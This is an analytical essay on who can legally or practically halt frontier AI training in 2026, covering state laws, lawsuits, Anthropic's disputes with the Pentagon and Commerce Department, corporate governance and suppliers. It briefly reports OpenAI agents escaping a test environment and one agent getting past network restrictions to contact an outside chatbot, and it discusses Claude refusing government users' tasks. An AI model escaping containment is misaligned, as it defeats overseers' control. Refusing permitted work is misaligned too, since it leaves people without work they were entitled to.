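States have gone further than the federal government in requiring AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some activity that never leads to a public release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation but has no power under the law to halt a model.

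New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans, incident reports and fines. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. States can also prohibit particular uses of AI, as Illinois did in 2025 when it barred companies from offering therapy by chatbot. Banning a use does not stop anyone from training the model, however, and Congress could override state laws with a federal one.

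Attorneys general can ask courts for more than these statutes provide, because laws against deceptive or unfair business practices let judges order a company to change its conduct. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October and want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. In response to Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models. Because the company had chosen to pause, the court did not have to decide whether it could order a pause. OpenAI's pause ended in October.

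The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits made the broadest request on November 12, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The plaintiffs want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Such an order would cover training as well as release.

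The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to stop business practices that violate other laws. They argue, among other things, that the companies are creating a public nuisance. This is an ambitious use of a statute more often used against misleading advertising. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted staff time diverted to fighting a practice as such a loss. The companies can argue that California's legislature chose to require disclosure when it considered frontier AI in SB 53, and that a judge should not replace this choice with a ban.

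A judge who overcame these doubts would still have to define the ban. A model can improve at programming while getting worse at something else, so the order would need a test for "more capable" and someone to run it. The order could have quick effects even if a higher court later reversed it. In California, an injunction that only forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it. A trial judge in San Francisco might therefore stop several of the world's leading developers for months, though most Americans, and everyone abroad, had no part in choosing that judge.

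### The gap between training and release

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, before any public release was at issue. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, the company took days to discover the escape. Export letters and pre-release tests can do little about danger at that stage. Now that President Trump has repealed Biden's reporting order, no general federal law requires a developer to tell the government that it has begun a large training run. Officials may learn about a dangerous run from the company, from an employee or from the damage it causes.

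Congress could pass a statute that required developers to report large training runs and let an official halt them. A court might halt a run with an injunction, but only if someone sued. Unless the president has a constitutional power that courts have never recognised, the developer can lawfully continue until Congress or a court acts, even if most officials think the run should stop.

A president has no legal authority over training but might use other powers to stop it. The administration could threaten to restrict exports of a developer's current products, or to stop buying them, unless the company paused its next training run. A company that depended on those sales might well give in, and unless it sued, no judge would have the chance to rule against the demand.

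## What did the 2026 disputes between Anthropic and the US government show?

In 2026 the US government used its purchasing power and its export powers against Anthropic, and the company responded in opposite ways. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, then sued over the penalties. In June it withdrew two models worldwide within hours of receiving a letter it thought was mistaken. These events are good evidence about whom a frontier developer obeys, but they are hard to compare because the two orders differed in their legal force and in the threats behind them.

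### The June letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards against misuse, including for cyberattacks. Someone soon told the government about a way around them. Rozenshtein writes that this was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12.

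The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for every customer and kept its other models running. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Rozenshtein thinks it was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. Users regained some access before the government lifted the order on June 30, eighteen days after sending it.

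The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to the letter reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a universal way around them.

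Part of this disagreement is about how good a safeguard has to be. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, so if one narrow failure justified a recall, almost no new model could be released. That argument is strong if other models could do the same things, but much weaker if the bypass exposed abilities that only Fable 5 had. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing the evidence.

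Some evidence also suggested a grudge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But officials could also have singled out Fable 5 because it was the model they had received a report about.

### Was using Fable 5 an export?

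Bloomberg made the letter public on June 16, and its legal reasoning was thin. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied to nearly everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

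Even if both provisions covered the models, the government still had to show that letting a foreigner use one was an export. The letter covered sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreign nationals. But the Commerce Department had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a competitor asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this, so it can hardly claim that access gives nothing away. In response, the Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the export rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner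 in the United States as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating the model's answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This fits the government's stated worry better, but the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

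On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington. It argued that remote use of a model is not a release, and that the models and their answers are "informational materials" of the kind Congress has protected from sanctions. The government lifted the directive a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

The government had a fairly good case for restricting foreign employees who handled the weights, but a weak one for restricting customers. But the customer restriction cut off access to the models worldwide, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The next developer to receive such a letter will be just as unsure whether it is lawful.

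### The Pentagon's demand

The earlier dispute began as an argument over contract terms. Judge Rita Lin recounts its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system rather than a person controls the use of deadly force.

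In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people from them.

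Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and said he found the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no business that worked with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

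Agencies began to comply the same day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". The Pentagon's legal paperwork came later, with a four-page risk assessment dated March 2 and the formal designation dated March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official who wrote the assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

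The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Congress requires challenges under the newer statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting the Pentagon's national security systems | Protecting federal purchasing more generally |
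| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

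### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on March 26, and ruled against all three on August 27. She read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks by hostile suppliers. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and she did not think being stubborn in a negotiation made a company an adversary of the United States.

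The Pentagon's technical case had also narrowed. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what users asked the model. By the summer, the government was arguing only that Anthropic might hide something in a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested every model before use and could decline to install a new one.

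She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The documents did not refer to the company as a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the disagreement. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin thought the evidence suggested otherwise. She found that the government had violated due process as well, because the penalties took effect before Anthropic could answer the accusations.

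Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that the government had gone well beyond a customer's role by barring Anthropic from every agency, telling other companies to boycott it and trying to make a public example of it. She called this "sovereign" power, meaning the power to govern, not the supreme power Austin was looking for. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere and rejected a separate claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

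### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

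Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion, and his argument rests on the word "manipulate". He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this deliberately changes how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train a future Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

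Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic submitted press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

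Lin had treated similar evidence as trivial. She discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. In the case of the military operation, an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor a question, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

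The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 does not. That reconciles the two courts on the definitions, but their findings on why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. Lin found that officials were punishing speech, while Katsas found that they were responding to the rejection of a contract term they considered essential. Katsas also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the § 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

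Katsas's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad to limit the Secretary much. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them would be manipulating their products in his sense, and the Secretary could choose which to exclude. But the Secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive would work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes. How much these requirements protect developers depends on how closely judges examine the findings, and here the majority deferred to the Pentagon.

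Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she said the Pentagon had not supported its claim of any risk, let alone a significant one, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She also asked Anthropic's lawyer whether she had missed some evidence that the company was a bad actor. Party loyalty alone does not explain the split, because Republican presidents appointed all three judges. Trump appointed the two in the majority, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

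On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

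For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling gave Anthropic little help with defence work because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, the government only had to win once. The case also shows how much can happen before a court decides. In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and the deadline passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

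### Did Anthropic have a veto over the military?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation rests on a serious argument. Americans elect a president and a Congress, not Amodei, to decide how the country fights and what surveillance the law allows. If Congress has left a use of AI lawful and the president wants it, a supplier that forbids it substitutes its judgment for theirs. Katsas similarly wrote that in a republic the president and the Secretary must balance the risks of a new technology.

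Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a narrower and better version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping some control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on, because commanders then can't be sure the product will work when they need it. Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon phone it for permission whenever it wanted an exception. If officers had to make such a call during an attack, it would be reasonable to describe Anthropic's power as a "veto".

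Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is not governing. The company never claimed that it could forbid the Pentagon to build autonomous weapons, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon had final authority over the decision, and Anthropic could only decide whether to take part.

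Both sides appeal to democracy, but the Pentagon's argument is incomplete. A Secretary of Defense is not elected either, and gets much of his authority from statutes. No statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, as the government's own lawyers admitted. If respect for elected institutions means that a company should not add to the limits Congress has set, then it also rules out a Secretary claiming powers that Congress never gave him.

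A supplier's control depends a good deal on whether it relies on a contract or on training. Anthropic's contract could not stop Pentagon officials from breaking its two restrictions. If they had, the company might not have found out, and it could only have complained or sued. A refusal that Anthropic trained into Claude would work without the Pentagon's consent, and an officer in the middle of an operation could not appeal it. Katsas was right to see this as a different kind of power, although the Pentagon can test for such refusals and reject a model that has them.

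Refusing to sell would also look more like governing if every leading developer refused the same thing. The Pentagon would then have to use a worse model, build its own or ask Congress to compel a sale, and until one of these worked, a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. In 2026 the Pentagon could buy from a competitor, so the charge that Anthropic held a veto seems wrong in the case of its contract.

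### Austin, Hart and Schmitt on the same events

The June letter fits well with Austin's account of a command as a wish backed by a threat. The government stated what it wanted, and wilful disobedience was punishable by fines and prison. Anthropic thought the letter was wrong but obeyed it before the weekend was over.

Austin's theory fits the events of February less well. Anthropic defied a threat that it later estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Austin never said that threats always work, so the refusal does not refute him, but the size of the threat does not explain why the company gave way in June and not in February. In court the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have escaped the penalties by agreeing. If so, the penalties were not what Austin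 called a sanction, which is harm for disobeying, although Hegseth's ultimatum had certainly sounded like a threat that Anthropic could avoid by giving in.

Hart would say that Anthropic refused the February demand but complied with the June letter because the demand was made in a negotiation, while the letter was an exercise of legal power. In February Anthropic had no legal duty to sign a new contract, so it refused, and when the Pentagon imposed a legal penalty, it went to court within a week. In June it called the letter a "legal directive" and complied, though it complained that the letter fell short of a fair statutory process.

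Officials' behaviour supports Hart more strongly. After announcing its decision on social media, the Pentagon produced a risk assessment, a written determination and letters to Congress, because the statutes required them. Its lawyers told Lin that Hegseth had no authority to order his boycott of Anthropic, and asked her to assume that he could not have meant it. When Lin blocked the measures in March, the government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her ruling. By April there were reports that agencies had begun to use an earlier Mythos model.

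A reader of Schmitt would answer that the law mostly formalized a political choice that had already been made. Trump and Hegseth acted on February 27, agencies obeyed them that afternoon, and the Pentagon gave its reasons the following week. The June letter took effect four days before the public could read its legal basis, and it ended before the main legal question was settled.

This describes the timing accurately, but it does not make the president sovereign in Schmitt's sense. A judge blocked the February orders within a month, and the ordinary law stayed in force throughout. Section 4713 also allows the Secretary to act immediately when he finds an urgent threat to national security, so Congress had already decided by statute who could make that judgment. Dyzenhaus's worry about grey holes seems to fit the case better than Schmitt's theory. Anthropic got a hearing on the § 4713 designation,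 but the majority deferred so heavily to the Pentagon that the hearing may have changed very little.

The facts do not show which of these theories best explains Anthropic's conduct, because too much changed between February and June. The June letter plausibly had the force of law and carried criminal penalties. It was also easier to obey, since it cost the company sales for a while but did not require it to give up a principle. Any of these differences could explain why Anthropic complied. A better test would be an order that a court had already declared void but that still carried a serious threat, because a company acting from fear would obey it and one that cared only about legality would not.

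The officials' conduct is also only moderate evidence that a president will obey the courts when the stakes are high. Lin's injunction was easy for the Pentagon to obey because it could still exclude Claude under § 4713. Compliance would have been much stronger evidence if she had ordered the military to keep using Claude during a war. Neither dispute tested anyone's power over training. The 2026 orders restricted who could use, buy or handle Anthropic's finished models, but the company remained free to train new ones.

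## Who has the last word inside the company and among those it depends on?

Throughout these disputes, the companies themselves decided whether to start or stop a training run. Executives normally make that decision, and company law determines who can overrule them. But in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, the directors clearly had the legal right to decide and still could not enforce their decision.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

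Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business. The board appoints the chief executive, whom it can dismiss at any time, and can reverse an executive's decision to train a model. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them, and they vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, but they can't run the business themselves. A shareholder with 90% of the votes who wanted to halt a training run would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

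Delaware courts will not normally ask whether a board's decision was wise if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. A shareholder would therefore probably lose a lawsuit over the board's decision to stop a profitable run or to let a risky one continue.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which changes what their directors may consider. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors a better defence if they sacrifice profit for safety. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest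 gets, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a model can't sue the directors for neglecting the public. At a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to pause training but will rarely force them to.

### Who can remove the chief executive?

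| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can replace the board | Who can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | An independent trust, for most seats; the founders, for the rest | Executives; the board |
| OpenAI | The board | The OpenAI Foundation | Executives and safety staff; the board |
| Meta | The board, in practice only with Mark Zuckerberg's consent | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg and his executives; the board on paper |
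| Google | Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Google DeepMind's managers; Alphabet's chief executive; its board |
| SpaceX | In practice, nobody without Elon Musk's consent | Musk | Musk and his executives; the board on paper |

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. It has been a listed company since November 19, 2026, and two of its five classes of shares matter most for control. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. An entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic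 raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven decides how to use the Class F share. The others could therefore outvote Amodei.

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly but has to elect directors who will, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so the trustees could not simply order a training run to stop.

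Even the trust's majority on the board may be less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, while other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the first six directors split evenly over whether to dismiss Amodei, the founders would have had a say in choosing the tiebreaker.

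Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, but expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If that is right, the trust will be a stronger check on Amodei's successors than it is on Amodei. The trustees will also be hard to replace. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a trust whose trustees choose their own successors.

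OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answers to the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove that board's members. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI made several commitments to them. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

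Unusually, two elected officials, the attorneys general, can go to court to enforce these undertakings, but they can't dismiss Altman. The safety committee's clearest power is still over releases. Peters reported in September 2024, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, that the committee could delay launches. It is less certain that it could stop a training run without the board's support. The foundation could remove the company's directors, but it also had little independence at first, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

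At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds most of the votes, so directors who dismissed him could expect to lose their seats. Other shareholders can do little except complain. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders for years over children's safety before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with theirs, but neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has to win a vote among co-founders.

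Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a much larger company. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, no longer manage it but together hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Pichai has no voting block to protect him and would be much easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. Alphabet could also stop one of DeepMind's training runs without dismissing anyone, by giving the computing power to another part of the business.

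### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit subsidiary. Investors, chiefly Microsoft, had put billions of dollars into the subsidiary but had no vote on who sat on the board. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire him to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. By then the board had appointed two interim chief executives in succession. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including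 Helen Toner, gave up their seats. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Like Hart's Rex II, the second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had a valid title although no one was in the habit of obeying him. OpenAI's employees accepted that the board had the right to appoint Shear, but most, unlike Rex II's subjects, were not prepared to obey him.

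Austin's question about obedience therefore predicts the result better than the company's legal documents do. But the board's legal right still mattered. Altman could not just return and start giving orders, because everyone involved thought that only the board could reinstate him. His supporters instead pressured the directors until they used their legal power to reverse their decision and let others take their places.

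The employees did not defy the law either, since anyone may threaten to resign. One successful ultimatum does not make OpenAI's staff the rulers of the company by Austin's test. Loyalty to Altman may not have been their only motive. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money.

A board that wanted to stop a training run might be in a stronger position. Mass resignation is a much weaker threat against directors who want the work to stop than against directors who want the company to carry on, because engineers who have left OpenAI aren't training its models. In 2023, however, Microsoft was offering those engineers jobs where they could continue the work. The board could perhaps have stopped OpenAI, but it had no authority over what the engineers did at another company.

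Since then, the law has changed more than the balance of power. Investors now hold ordinary shares in OpenAI Group, the foundation has made promises to two attorneys general, and Altman has been back on the board since 2024. If the board dismissed him today on safety grounds, a state official might support it. But the board would still need the support of the staff, whose shares are worth far more than they were in 2023. Anthropic has partly formalized this kind of employee power by giving staff a special class of shares with votes on certain matters.

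### When a company stops itself

OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 without an outside order. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold. Under a new procedure reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the safety, security and research teams watching a training run must pause it if they receive an alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

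The next serious test came on September 20, when an AI agent that was supposed to be working offline got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic switch should have ended the run but failed, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted training on October 1 without access to the live internet, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

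The September pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its most valuable work and that its managers are sometimes willing to do so. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a long pause, or one that would let a competitor overtake the company. OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to start again. The new halt system makes an order to stop much more effective, but executives still have to give that order, and they can later order work to resume.

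A company's promise to stop in future has the weakness that Austin saw in a sovereign's promise to itself. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, criticizes the constitution Anthropic wrote to govern Claude's behavior on this ground. Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it. An employee who thinks a release is unsafe can object, but management makes the final decision. The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, whose enlightened policies had no institution to protect them after he died. The comparison is a little harsh now that the trust elects directors, though the trust can't enforce the constitution either. Such promises still matter a great deal in practice, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes AI companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs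 the most capable systems.

No company's promise binds its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI announced its pause in August, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The company also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build AI that helps improve AI. Hassabis has said he would reconsider the pace of development if he knew his peers felt the same.

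Executives can thus have full authority to stop their own company but believe that stopping would achieve little. Nobody has commanded them to continue, so neither Austin nor Hart would find a higher authority here. The executives may be exaggerating how little stopping would achieve, since that gives them a respectable reason to do what is profitable. But the belief could be sincere and well founded, in which case replacing the people at the top of one company would not change much.

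### Companies that supply the chips, the computing power and the money

A cloud provider could stop a training run faster than most regulators could, by switching off the machines. Google runs its own data centres and designs its own chips, so it is less exposed to that risk than Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from others. A provider's legal right to switch off a customer depends on their contract. If it did so without good reason, the developer could sue, but a court might not award damages until long after the run had failed.

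Providers have a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A supplier that cut it off would lose its share of that money. It might also damage its own investment, because Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the price of its share sale. Chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the sale. In some of these deals, money flows both ways. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it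 races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

These investments bring less formal control than their size suggests. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. They influence the company through what they can withhold or whom they talk to. Amazon's reported warning to the government in June 2026 affected Anthropic's business more than any shareholder vote has.

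Microsoft once had something closer to a veto. In 2023 OpenAI said that a safety board it shared with Microsoft had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level. The board reviewed GPT-4, but it had no say over which models to train.

Chip makers' leverage works more slowly. Nvidia could refuse to sell a developer its next generation of chips but could not take back those already installed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and others, is harder to replace. Stopping production would affect nearly every developer, though training runs already under way could continue. It would also ruin TSMC's own business, and the company is subject to Taiwan's government and to American pressure.

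Investors have the least power over a company that has already raised plenty of money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the $69.8 billion of its commitments that fall due within a year, and it raised tens of billions more in November. But it can't meet the rest of its commitments from savings, so over several years it depends on the confidence of customers and investors. If they lost confidence, the next model could be smaller or later, though they would have no direct way to stop the current one.

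### Authority over what the model does

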